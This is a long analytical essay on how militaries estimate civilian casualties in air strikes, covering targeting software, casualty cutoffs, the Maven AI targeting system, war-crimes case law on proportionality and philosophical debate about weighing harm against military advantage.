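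If that is right, somebody compared harm with advantage. But the advantage depended on whether al-Majid was in the house. If the chance was one in five, the expected advantage was a fifth of the value of killing him, while the neighbours were in danger whether or not he was there. The estimate does not include that probability, so the commander had to supply it. Each failed strike was a reason to lower it, yet Human Rights Watch reported that the military did not decide to stop the practice during major combat.

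As a Pentagon analyst, Marc Garlasco used Bugsplat to study targets and reduce the risk to civilians, and he watched the bomb hit in Basra on live video from a drone. "We cheered when the bomb went in," he told Mother Jones. He joined Human Rights Watch days after Baghdad fell, and he soon stood in the crater talking to survivors, including a labourer who had lost seven members of his family. Because Garlasco investigated the site for Human Rights Watch, his account does not independently confirm the organisation's figures. It is more useful for understanding how analysts made the estimates. They combined a detailed blast pattern with a poor guess at who lived inside it. Garlasco told Defense Daily that his team took its population figures for Iraq from historical census data, which he was sure were very old.

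### What the later tools automated

DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* describes the tools now in use. It is the Pentagon weapons-testing office's annual account of the technical group that publishes the collateral effects radii. The main program is the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE), which an analyst uses to locate and describe the target, choose a weapon, measure exact coordinates, estimate collateral damage and produce the graphics for the file. The JMEM Weaponeering System (JWS) does the calculations for the weapon, and the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool (DCiDE) does those for the collateral damage estimate.

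| Tool | What the software does | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bugsplat, later FAST-CD | Predicts the pattern of damage from a given bomb and delivery | The weapon to try, and the number of people nearby |
| JWS | Estimates the aimpoint, delivery conditions and number of weapons needed | The effect the commander wants |
| DCiDE | Estimates collateral damage by the Joint Chiefs' method | Positive identification, and any better knowledge of who is present |
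| DIEE | Measures coordinates, links to JWS and DCiDE, and produces graphics | The target, and the decision to attack it |

Putting these steps in one program saves time and prevents copying errors. It also gives the person who approves the strike a finished graphic, so the analyst's warnings about assumptions matter more.

The technical group has been working on one of the gaps the Joint Chiefs of Staff admitted, the effect of debris from buildings. It has detonated buried munitions, including one under a two-storey building, and measured the debris, the craters and the shock through the ground. DOT&E's 2023 edition of the same account says that uncertainty in predictions of these effects must be kept as small as possible, because DCiDE and JWS rely on faster models built on those predictions. The group also updated the tables of collateral effects radii that year and reduced their margins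 of error.

All this improves the modeling of physical effects, but hardly any of it concerns military advantage. The tool that comes closest to addressing military advantage is WARPATH, a workflow program the group is developing with other Pentagon offices. According to DOT&E, it will let users link the effect they want from a strike to a particular task in the operational plan. A commander could then see what the attack was supposed to contribute. That would help in judging proportionality, but the link wouldn't show how much the task matters or whether another strike has already accomplished it.

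The accuracy of the estimates is also disputed. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how well a single tool such as DCiDE reduced civilian casualties, because many other factors affect the result. Larry Lewis, who had worked on a 2010 civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said such statistics were practical and necessary, given the differences he had seen between predicted and actual harm. Garlasco said that he had not seen the Pentagon compare predicted and actual harm properly in more than twenty years, and that a proper comparison had been impossible since ground investigations stopped in 2015.

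The Pentagon now collects more of the data needed for such a comparison. In 2023 the technical group gathered more than 90,000 reports, images and other products from strikes in three regions, partly to check its tools. But overhead video shows damage to buildings much better than it shows how many people were inside. The group may therefore be able to correct the blast models but still learn little about the population figures, which are the weaker part of the estimate.

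### The casualty cutoff from 2001 to 2018

The retired air force officer Peter Gersten traces the cutoff to 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten, who ran the Predator cell, told Defense Daily that a Central Command lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were around Omar. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans never caught him.

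Some months later, Central Command held a conference to set casualty numbers in advance. Gersten says the numbers were "primarily to use against those that were questioning" commanders' authority, mainly lawyers. By his account, a general with a number from the President could tell the lawyer, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in."

The lawyer and the officers were arguing about distinction that night, specifically whether the four people were civilians. With a cutoff of six, staff could have counted all four as civilians and attacked anyway, without finding out whether they were. Gersten says the aim was to free the commander to judge proportionality without interference, but the general in his hypothetical only compares two numbers, so if anyone had weighed Omar's importance, it was whoever chose the cutoff.

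That earlier weighing had some substance, because the numbers varied with the target. Gersten recalled a cutoff of thirty for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. This scale is the closest the American record comes to putting numbers on military advantage, though it was based on the target's rank. Gersten is one officer recalling events long afterwards, and he thinks the cutoff was a mistake because it ignored the confusion of combat. Still, he was in the room in 2001 and later worked under the system he criticises.

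The limit was thirty for Iraq in 2003, and the term "non-combatant cutoff value" was in use by 2011. During much of the Obama administration the cutoff for most targets was zero, so any strike on them with expected civilian casualties needed higher approval. David Deptula, a retired air force general who directed the air operations centre early in the Afghan war, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that planners told him in 2015 that approval of a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He blames rules that, for some targets, required certainty that there would be no collateral damage. He also argues that such caution prolongs wars and gives groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

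Gersten's experience of urgent strikes was different. In 2015 and 2016 he was a deputy commander of the campaign against Islamic State. When he needed a cutoff of fourteen or fifteen, he called his superior, General Sean MacFarland, or woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command. Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". Gersten took this to mean that he should make his own proportionality judgment.

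A referral that always gets the same answer is a weak check, although officers may have held back requests they expected Austin to refuse. Having to wake a general and ask for a particular number may still have made Gersten think harder. He says commanders relied on the law and their own judgment when they had to exceed the cutoff. He does not describe what they considered when the estimate for a strike was below it, which is the case that matters most in deciding whether the number replaced their judgment.

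By then MacFarland and Austin were leaving many decisions to subordinate commanders. At the end of 2016 the military relaxed its rules of engagement, and the period of near-universal zero cutoffs ended. In 2018 the Pentagon removed cutoff values from its doctrine. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that the cutoffs had been neither effective nor useful.

The question of restoring them came up a few years later, when the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Austin was drafting a new policy on civilian harm. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths, wanted a check of this kind. He argued that commanders in the air are cut off from people on the ground, and that casualties fall when leaders set a low limit and rise when they allow more. His argument is about the effect of a limit and doesn't depend on how carefully anyone weighs a strike.

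Garlasco shares Woods's concern about civilian deaths but thought the cutoff had served little purpose because nobody had checked the estimates it relied on. In his view, a wider programme of civilian harm mitigation had replaced it, with training, casualty tracking, investigations and payments to victims. These measures may save lives, but they don't set the point at which a duty officer should consult a superior.

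Abolishing the cutoff removed the easiest way for staff to avoid judging proportionality, which was to say that estimated casualties were below it. It also removed a reason to raise the question with a superior. The change in doctrine alone does not show which effect was greater, because that depends on what commanders did next.

### The civilian harm plan and its reversal

In 2022 Austin signed a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which he said built on the work of his predecessors. It set out measures to reduce civilian casualties in counterterrorism operations and large wars. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would develop training and doctrine, as Congress had required. The most relevant change for collateral damage estimates was in record-keeping. In 2023 DOT&E cited the plan as a reason for the technical group to preserve details of strikes for later use.

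The second Trump administration has tried to close the centre. An unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2025 that the administration could not do so unless Congress changed the law. The technical group still collects strike records, but DOT&E's description of that work for 2025 lists its purposes as analysis, training and checks on the tools, and no longer cites the plan. The collection has survived as a way to improve weapons planning. That purpose gives it some protection, but planners and people investigating civilian deaths need different things from the records.

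Deptula doubts that counterinsurgency procedures would suit a war with China, in which he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. The official replied that speed raises the risk to civilians, and that any measure that reduces that risk even slightly is worth considering.

### The Maven Smart System

The 2026 war with Iran came close to Deptula's numbers. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply artificial intelligence to surveillance video. The software company Palantir now builds the system, and all the American regional commands use it. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent budget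 item, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box. When a user selects a target, the system ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Probasco (2024) adds in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the software routes each request through the chain of command for approval. The Pentagon's head of artificial intelligence said in 2026 that this work had previously needed eight or nine systems, and in September he put the number at "six, eight, ten", Defense One reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

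The gains in speed are large. In exercises, about twenty soldiers using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders told Probasco that they hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike, or one every 3.6 seconds. Even if twenty people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Over Iran, the pace was about 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, though several commanders presumably shared the approvals and staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand.

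Bugsplat needed five to ten minutes per run, so four to seven analysts working around the clock could have kept up with that pace. The commander's judgment is harder to speed up than the estimate, because a commander's attention is much scarcer and software cannot shorten the time it takes to think about whether a particular headquarters is worth four lives. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of judgment, but the results it gives are about speed and staffing.

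Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, while the tools turned hours or days of work into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in weapons with autonomous functions, but Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, notes that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Human approval also meets that standard more easily than it meets the proportionality rule. A person who confirms that the yellow box contains a missile launcher has made a real decision about distinction, but may not have considered whether the strike would harm people next door.

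Maven may also begin to influence how commanders assess military advantage. A former technology chief of the project said that language models in the system can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and suggest courses of action. A target's importance depends heavily on the enemy's intentions, which earlier tools left entirely to people to interpret. A commander who relied on the models' interpretation would be using software to judge part of the military advantage as well.

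### Does Maven estimate collateral damage?

The public record does not show whether Maven itself estimates collateral damage. CSIS lists six basic capabilities from Palantir's documents, including target management and image recognition but not collateral damage estimation. But the list is not complete, and Probasco deliberately withholds details of a system in operational use. DOT&E assigns the estimate to DCiDE and does not mention Maven. However, the Pentagon's head of artificial intelligence says that staff can now go from identifying a target to attacking it in one system. If that is literally true, Maven must produce the estimate, import it from DCiDE or let users proceed without one.

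At a 2025 exhibition, Palantir engineers demonstrated a related product, the "Collateral Concern Check", which searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian places. The search always includes the no-strike list, and users choose the radius, any other data to search and how often to run the check. As the engineers described it to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the check finds places but does not estimate casualties. It resembles the first level of the Joint Chiefs' method, except that users can choose a radius unrelated to the weapon.

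The check could nevertheless improve on the old estimate in one respect, by using more current data about who is near a target. Palantir wants to add phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers, and another of its programs can already flag civilians detected by image-recognition software for a user to confirm or reject. Garlasco had wanted phone data because it would show who was there that day instead of at the last census. The calculation might then include passers-by, whom the manuals leave out as unpredictable.

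An estimate such as "six casualties at night" at least gives the officer approving a strike a figure to weigh against the value of the target. If the officer sees only a check that found no protected sites within 200 metres, they could easily take that to mean that no civilians are at risk, even if thirty people live in unlisted houses on the same street.

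## Court decisions and legal argument on the reasonable commander

An officer who approves a strike may later have to defend it to a prosecutor or a court. The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the same information, but lawyers disagree on how much harm such a commander would accept. Wright (2012), in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, recalls putting the question to a panel in 2007, when he was an American army lawyer about to deploy to Iraq. The answers from an Israeli military lawyer, an ICRC legal adviser and an American commentator ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was "unreasonable". The casualty estimate is often the only number in the file, which makes it tempting to settle what was reasonable by that number.

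### Where the standard comes from

Additional Protocol I does not mention a reasonable commander. In *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, Henderson and Reece (2018) point out that the proportionality duty falls on anyone who plans, decides upon or carries out an attack. The reasonable commander is only the standard for judging what those people did, and it applies to a pilot or a duty officer as much as to a general.

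The reasonable commander test became prominent in 2000, after the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked a committee whether NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia called for a criminal investigation. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value civilian harm and military advantage differently, and it chose the reasonable commander's values as the standard. It conceded that commanders from different military traditions might disagree in close cases, but expected them to agree in many others.

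The committee applied this test to a missile strike on the Serbian state television station in Belgrade, which killed between ten and seventeen people. It called the toll high but not "clearly disproportionate". Wright notes that the committee's analysis left out the number of casualties NATO had expected, which the test required. The committee worked entirely from documents, most of them public, and did not visit Yugoslavia.

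In 2003 the tribunal's judges convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo for twenty-three months. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. For a conviction, the attacker must also have acted wilfully and known that the casualties would be excessive. One attack was the shelling of a football match in the Dobrinja district. The judges accepted that a significant number of soldiers were there, but found that an attack on a crowd of about 200, many of them children, would clearly have been disproportionate. They did not need population density tables to reach that conclusion. Henderson and Reece regret that the court did not need to analyse the test further, which left little guidance for harder cases.

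Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, an individual can be punished for a disproportionate attack only if the harm was "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage and the attacker knew that it would be. An attack can therefore breach the proportionality rule without being a crime under the statute. As of 2012, Wright knew of no successful prosecution under this provision.

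The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, issued in 2015 and amended in 2016 and 2023, calls for good-faith decisions based on the information available at the time. It also cautions that weighing harm against advantage may not lend itself to quantitative analysis, because the two are unlike. Henderson and Reece single out the manual for treating the subject in detail, since most other military manuals simply recite the rule.

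Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The judges asked whether a reasonable commander "was permitted to make" the decision, rather than what they would have decided themselves. In a passage quoted in *Reframing the Proportionality Principle*, they described a "zone of proportionality" within which several decisions may be lawful, and said the court's role is to ensure that decisions stay within it. Two reasonable commanders can therefore disagree about the command post beside the bakery and both act lawfully.

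Wright proposes a partly subjective test in which a court accepts the commander's own good-faith assessments of harm and advantage, then decides whether a reasonable commander would find the harm excessive. He takes this test from an earlier book by Henderson, but the passage he quotes is stricter because the court must also consider whether a reasonable person would have expected the harm. If a commander sincerely but foolishly believes that a crowded street is empty, a court would accept that belief under Wright's test but could reject it under Henderson's wording or the Galić judgment.

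### What the commander could have known

The law judges a commander's decision by the expected harm, because a rule can only guide people by what they can know when they act. Suppose two commanders approve identical strikes in different towns, each with four expected casualties. In one town the bakery has closed early and nobody is hurt, while in the other a delivery has drawn a crowd that nobody could have foreseen and twelve people die. The two decisions are equally lawful or unlawful. A reckless strike breaches the proportionality rule even if it happens to kill nobody.

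Townley, in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, observes that the United Nations and civil society groups often lack access to internal targeting data and therefore judge attacks by their effects. The casualty estimate has legal value here because it records what the attackers expected before they knew the outcome. Armies that keep their estimates secret make it harder for anyone to apply the test that they themselves endorse.

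"Expected" also needs a definition. A group of experts convened by a Harvard research programme, whose commentary Wright discusses, took it to mean "more likely than not". That fits poorly with the way analysts measure risk. Each of the thirty people at the outdoor market just beyond the level 3 radius has a 9 percent chance of a serious wound, so no individual is more likely than not to suffer one. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.91³⁰, or about 94 percent. Under the experts' definition, a commander would therefore count this harm if he considered the crowd as a whole, but not if he considered each person separately. Only the first approach makes sense, because the rule concerns the total harm from an attack.

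The experts applied the same definition to the anticipated advantage. Read strictly, it means that an attacker with a one-in-five chance of finding a general at home anticipates no advantage from the attack, rather than a fifth of the value of killing him. A commander who counts the general's full value is wrong under either method.

### Must a commander use the tool?

One argument for making the estimate a legal duty is that attackers must take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, so they must use software if it can show that a smaller bomb would spare a bakery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff lend this some support by defining feasible precautions as those practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs, and saying their estimation method addresses that requirement.

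This argument is persuasive for planned strikes. An army that owns the software, employs trained analysts and has a week to prepare will struggle to explain why it skipped the estimate. Lack of time can be a weak excuse even for urgent targets. Bugsplat could have finished several runs in the forty-five minutes before the bombs fell on al-Mansur in 2003.

Still, the law requires the precaution, and the software is only one way to take it. A ground commander who has watched a building all day may know more about who is inside than he could learn from a population table. The Joint Chiefs exempt many direct-fire weapons from the estimate and say the method does not limit the right of self-defence when troops are in contact with the enemy.

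### Is following the procedure a defence?

Commanders can argue that following an approved procedure is evidence that they acted reasonably. The Galić test requires reasonable use of the available information, and a complete file can show this by recording who identified the target, how old the imagery was, which weapons the staff rejected and how many casualties they expected. A commander who skipped these steps would have only his memory as evidence.

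The file is weaker evidence if its information was bad or left out something the commander knew. If a patrol has reported a wedding next door, an estimate based on an ordinary night does not protect an officer who heard the report. The estimate is also weaker evidence if the staff adjusted their assumptions until the result fell below the cutoff, so a prosecutor would want to see the earlier runs as well as the final one.

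Even an accurate estimate covers only the expected civilian harm, not the military advantage it must be weighed against, so following the procedure cannot be a complete defence. Wright makes this objection to the American method, which he calls a useful institutional mechanism that "fails to answer what constitutes excessive collateral damage". The Harvard experts agreed that a threshold for referring strikes to higher command neither removes the duty to assess proportionality nor makes an attack lawful. An accurate estimate of four civilian casualties may be the best evidence against a commander who ordered a strike on a single lookout.

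The objection hardly matters when the expected harm is close to zero. Varying the cutoff by type of target also addresses part of it, though someone still has to check the particular target's value.

American doctrine has sometimes included guidance on judging military advantage. The army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual, as Wright quotes it, compares civilian losses with "how much harm the targeted insurgent could do if allowed to escape". That harm depends on the individual, so staff cannot measure it by counting dead insurgents. A strike on an unimportant insurgent may therefore be disproportionate even when the estimate of civilian casualties is low.

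Wright's experience suggests that the problem is practical. In training, in war games and as a legal adviser to a divisional headquarters in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, he found that American staff relied almost exclusively on the rules of engagement to assess targets and proportionality. Instructors rarely encouraged lawyers to apply the treaty and customary rules first. He believed commanders and staff were acting in good faith. His account comes from one lawyer in one period, but it describes how people who mean to obey the law can come to treat compliance with orders as compliance with the law.

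### Do armies with the tool face a stricter test?

If every well-equipped army uses a standard estimate, a court may come to expect one from any reasonable commander. The same strike could then be unlawful for an army that had the software and did not use it, but lawful for a militia without it. Critics can object that this is unfair to the army that invested in protecting civilians, and also worry that poorer forces will be held to an American standard they cannot meet.

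The Joint Chiefs of Staff try to prevent the second outcome. They state in their instruction that the method "should not be construed as state practice with respect to customary international law", and that it neither limits nor increases anyone's legal rights and obligations. Customary law develops from what states do when they believe that the law requires it. The United States says that it uses the method for efficiency and as a matter of policy, which denies others the evidence they would need to claim that every army must do the same.

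The disclaimer gives an American commander much less protection. A court could find, without relying on custom, that he should have used the software, because the duty to take feasible precautions already depends on what each attacker has available. The Galić test likewise puts the reasonable person in the attacker's actual circumstances. The instruction also orders regional commanders to apply the method when they evaluate proportionality, so an officer who ignored it without a reason would have to answer to his superiors, whatever international law required.

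So the test is the same for everyone, but it can demand more of an army that knows more. Most standards of reasonable care work this way, and it seems right here too. Scholars whom Wright cites hold that an attacker may not deliberately ignore the facts and must evaluate all the information it has. An army that chose not to buy sensors or software in order to escape this demand would have trouble claiming good faith.

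### The 200-metre margin in Gotovina

Judges can also misuse numbers. In August 1995 Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled the town of Knin and three other towns during an offensive against the self-declared Serb republic in Croatia. The tribunal's trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets or at the towns themselves. In their April 2011 judgment, they accepted that the gunners might have been aiming at a known military target if the shell landed within 200 metres of it. They took the shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack, and sentenced Gotovina to twenty-four years in prison.

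The appeal judges overturned the convictions in November 2012, by three votes to two. All five agreed that the trial judges had not properly explained how they arrived at the 200-metre margin. No witness had proposed that figure, and the accuracy of artillery varies with the gun, the range, the weather and the quality of the target's coordinates. Without that margin, the majority thought too little evidence remained to prove that the shelling was unlawful.

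The collateral effects radius is a better number than the tribunal's margin because it is derived from weapons tests and an explicit formula for error. But a court could check it only with access to the secret tables, which an army may refuse to hand over. If an expert told judges that a house lay outside the radius but could not say how the radius was calculated, the expert would be asking them to accept another unexplained margin.

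The trial judges used the 200-metre standard to infer what the gunners were aiming at, so it concerned distinction. They also made a finding on proportionality. Croatian gunners had twice fired at an apartment building where the Serb leader Milan Martić was believed to be, and the judges called this disproportionate because of the risk to people living around it. On appeal, the majority criticised them for not concretely assessing the military advantage and for making no findings about the resulting damage or casualties. The first criticism applies equally to a staff that estimates casualties but does not assess military advantage. The second is harder to reconcile with a test based on foresight, because the number of people actually hurt is at most indirect evidence of what the gunners should have expected.

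### The tankers at Kunduz

On 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander at Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The tankers were stuck on a sandbank in the river, and many of the people around them were villagers who had come to collect fuel. The jets dropped two 500-pound bombs. Investigators never agreed on the number of dead, and estimates ranged from several dozen to about 140.

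Klein could see figures on the aircraft's video but could not identify them. He relied on an Afghan informant, who repeatedly assured the Germans by telephone that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. The pilots offered to fly low over the site first, which might have scattered the crowd, but Klein declined.

German federal prosecutors closed their investigation in April 2010. They accepted that Klein had not expected to harm civilians. They also argued that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to the advantage of destroying the tankers and the Taliban fighters with them. This argument did weigh harm against advantage, but it was strikingly permissive, since several dozen deaths would have exceeded the threshold of thirty at which targets went to Donald Rumsfeld in 2003.

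Relatives of the dead sued the German state. The Federal Court of Justice rejected their claim in 2016, holding that the law on state liability did not cover military operations abroad and that Klein had in any case not breached his duties. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights decided a case brought by Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons. It found that Germany's investigation had been adequate but did not rule on whether the strike had been lawful.

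These reviews show how much depends on who the commander believes is present. A casualty estimate might not have corrected Klein's belief. The American method lets current intelligence replace the population tables, so an analyst who trusted the informant would have recorded no civilians and made the same mistake. It is more useful to ask whether a reasonable commander would have relied on one man on a telephone, and whether a low pass would have lost any important advantage. The tankers were stuck, so it was not obvious that Klein had to act quickly.

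In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn considers how much a commander needs to know. He looks to the Fourth Amendment, the American constitutional rule on searches and seizures, for lessons about reasonableness in context. It requires police to have stronger grounds to arrest someone than to stop them briefly. By analogy, a single unverified source might justify sending a drone to look at the tankers, but not bombing a crowd around them. Corn opens with a judge's warning that military decisions often depend on information that would not be admissible in court. This is a serious obstacle to enforcing any minimum information requirement.

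### Power, water and later deaths

Some harm from an attack comes days or weeks later. Lawyers call this a reverberating effect, and a common example is hospital patients dying after a strike cuts off the electricity. Henderson and Reece argue that such harm counts only if it is an expected consequence of the attack. They set no fixed limit of time or distance, but exclude harm that is too remote or merely possible.

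Suppose a commander is considering an attack on a substation that supplies a hospital where twenty patients depend on ventilators. To apply the test, he needs to know how long the hospital's generator can run. If it has fuel for a day and engineers can restore the supply in six hours, deaths are only a possibility. If repairs will instead take a week and fighting has stopped fuel deliveries, deaths are an expected consequence and the commander has to weigh them.

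Henderson and Reece also object to counting distress. They criticise the tribunal's trial judges in Prlić, where Bosnian Croat forces had destroyed the Old Bridge at Mostar. The judges found the bridge essential to the opposing army's supplies but held its destruction disproportionate because it worsened the humanitarian situation and had a serious psychological effect on the Muslim population. Henderson and Reece argue that inconvenience, stress and fear are not civilian casualties or damage to civilian objects. They accept that a worse humanitarian situation can lead to deaths, but the judges had not identified any. The appeal judges later decided the point on other grounds and left the proportionality argument unresolved.

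Wright would count more effects. He tells commanders to consider short- and long-term consequences and to include every indirect effect they foresee. He also asks whether psychological suffering should still be excluded when it is no longer remote or unforeseen, as for people who live under constant drone patrols. The Harvard experts could not agree on whether to count indirect effects at all, but they agreed to exclude remote and unforeseen ones.

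The American estimate covers some delayed harm from what an attack releases, but not harm from the loss of a service. Specialists predict casualties from floods and toxic clouds, and a medical intelligence centre assesses contaminated food, water and soil. For lost services, the Joint Chiefs of Staff mostly ask whether the blast will damage a structure. A large irrigation canal in the outer half of the level 4 hazard area still gets a low result, and analysts can ignore irrigation channels less than three metres wide, even though a village may depend on one for its harvest.

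The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives the example of a power station whose destruction would soon kill patients at a connected hospital, and says that attackers should consider those deaths. The American estimation procedure has no step for counting them. A commander who relied only on the casualty estimate could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still leave out harm that the manual says he should consider.

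### Wright's seven steps

Wright proposes a method that makes the missing comparison explicit. The lawyer and staff work through seven steps:

1. Confirm that the target is a valid military objective.
2. Assess the intelligence on the target and its surroundings, and keep it current.
3. Look for a non-lethal alternative that offers the same advantage.
4. Take all feasible precautions, including warnings and the choice of weapon.
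5. Perform the proportionality test.
6. Make sure that the people carrying out the attack know when to cancel or suspend it.
7. Make sure that they take care to hit the right point with the least harm.

At the fifth step the commander rates both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, then looks up the result in a grid.

| Military advantage | Marginal harm | Moderate harm | Substantial harm |
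|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Excessive |
| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate? |

Wright's question mark reflects a disagreement over whether a great enough military advantage can justify extensive civilian losses. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol holds that it never can, while the Harvard experts thought that it could. Wright would resolve the doubt in favour of civilians. He says that in a counterinsurgency, American doctrine would have commanders refrain from attacking whenever the ratings for civilian harm and military advantage are equal.

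Wright illustrates the problem with a bridge in a city. Thirty-five enemy soldiers with a tank and four light armoured vehicles block the bridge, which is next to a three-storey apartment building that holds thirty-six to seventy-two civilians. An air strike could damage 15 percent of the building and kill or seriously wound four to nine civilians. Wright does not say whether the strike would be proportionate, but he offers sample bands for the harm in a footnote: up to one casualty is marginal, two to four is moderate, and five or more is substantial.

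If the commander rates the bridge as a moderate advantage, the strike is proportionate with four expected casualties and excessive with five. Both figures lie within Wright's estimate of four to nine. The American casualty factor could change the result further. Fifteen percent of the residents is roughly five to eleven people, which a factor of 1.0 leaves unchanged and a factor of 0.25 reduces to between one and three. The same strike could therefore fall into any of the three columns, depending on a rule about half the radius. The bands also put five deaths and fifty deaths in the same column.

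Wright offers no sample bands for advantage. He calls the comparison the objective part of his test, but once the commander has chosen two labels, reading the grid requires no judgment. The only difficult step is deciding whether the bridge offers a moderate or a substantial advantage, and a commander who wants to attack can choose the higher label. The method still improves on a worksheet that records only casualties, because it makes the commander assess the advantage in writing, and a lawyer or a court can then ask what supported that assessment.

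### Departing from the estimate

A commander may reject the estimate because he expects fewer casualties, for example if surveillance shows that the building is empty. He should be able to show what information he had, where it came from and how recent it was, since he is exposing people to a risk that the standard method would have counted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a similar requirement for new ways of reducing harm. Commanders may try techniques that the Joint Chiefs' instruction does not authorise, but the estimate must still include a version based on the approved techniques and published radii. A superior or a court can then see how much of the reduction came from the commander's own technique.

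A commander who expects more civilian harm than the software estimates must weigh the harm he actually expects. A low estimate does not excuse ignoring a credible report of a wedding. Refusing the strike needs little legal justification, because the proportionality rule never obliges anyone to attack. He may need to explain the refusal more fully within the army, where a high estimate should not be the only reason for delay. A cautious officer would do well to record the report, or the target's low value, along with his doubts about the estimate.

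A commander may also accept a high estimate and still approve the strike, but he has to identify an advantage that justifies it. According to the Harvard experts, a "concrete and direct" advantage cannot be based merely on hope or speculation. "The enemy uses this bridge" is too general, but a court can assess "a relief column will reach this bridge tonight, and there is no other crossing". The ICRC's commentary allows commanders "a fairly broad margin of judgment", but a writer for Just Security, a website on national security law, objected that this does not tell a commander how to exercise it. If he writes down his reason for the strike, he can at least show that he tried to exercise that judgment.

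The law requires commanders to be able to justify a strike whether they follow the software's output or depart from it, although Charles Dunlap expected only those who departed from it to have to explain themselves. A commander who approves a strike because the estimate is low must still be able to explain the target's military value.

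## Philosophical arguments about counted harm and uncounted advantage

A commander who has to justify a strike has a number for the harm but only a description of the advantage. The file on the command post beside the bakery lists the harm as four casualties and describes the advantage in a paragraph about who uses the house and what the enemy would lose without it. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh such different things, and critics and defenders of the estimate disagree about how the imbalance affects whoever weighs them.

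An Israeli decision of 6 September 2003 shows how loose the description can be. Eight Hamas leaders had gathered for lunch in a private house in a crowded part of Gaza. Dan Halutz, then the air force commander, compared it to having "bin Laden, Zarqawi, and Zawahiri in a meeting", according to The New York Sun's *Israel Faces 'Tragic Dilemma' Over Targeted Killing*. Avi Dichter, head of the internal security agency, called the guests "the terrorist dream team" and pushed for an all-out attack. But dozens of families lived in the building next door, and The American Spectator's *Israel's Debate Over Targeted Killings* says a one-ton bomb would have blown it out.

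Moshe Yaalon, the chief of staff, deliberated for most of the day before the air force dropped a quarter-ton bomb. It destroyed the third floor, but the leaders were eating on the ground floor and survived. Dichter and Yaalon were still arguing about it in public more than two years later. A more exact count of the families next door would not have helped them judge the military advantage of killing the eight men.

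### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that officers will give more weight to the casualty estimate than to the expected military advantage, because only the estimate is a number. An officer can compare an estimate with a cutoff, put it in a one-line summary and defend it later, but can do none of this with a paragraph about the value of destroying a command post. A busy officer may therefore decide by the estimate alone, and evidence of anchoring, the tendency of a figure to influence later judgments, makes this plausible. Officers could then reject an attack that would have saved a town because the estimate was high, or approve a worthless attack because it was low.

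The opposite prediction is that commanders will raise their estimate of the advantage until it justifies the harm, because nothing limits that estimate. Walzer (2020), in *Proportionality and Responsibility*, imagines a tank factory in a working-class district that supplies the German army in 1943. He writes that almost any number of civilian deaths could plausibly pass as "not disproportionate" to stopping the tanks. A staff could justify striking the command post in the same way, by describing its destruction as a step towards winning the war.

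The list of benefits can also grow to include relief from fear. Alec Walen, in *Proportionality, Psychic Harm, and the Day After*, argues that Israel's war in Gaza might look proportionate if one counts psychic harm, mainly the harm of living in terror. He adds that this could be true only if the war does not impose a greater psychic burden on nearly all Gazans than Israelis hope to avoid. Counting the Israelis' relief but not the Gazans' fear would make the war look more proportionate, even if the casualty figures stayed the same.

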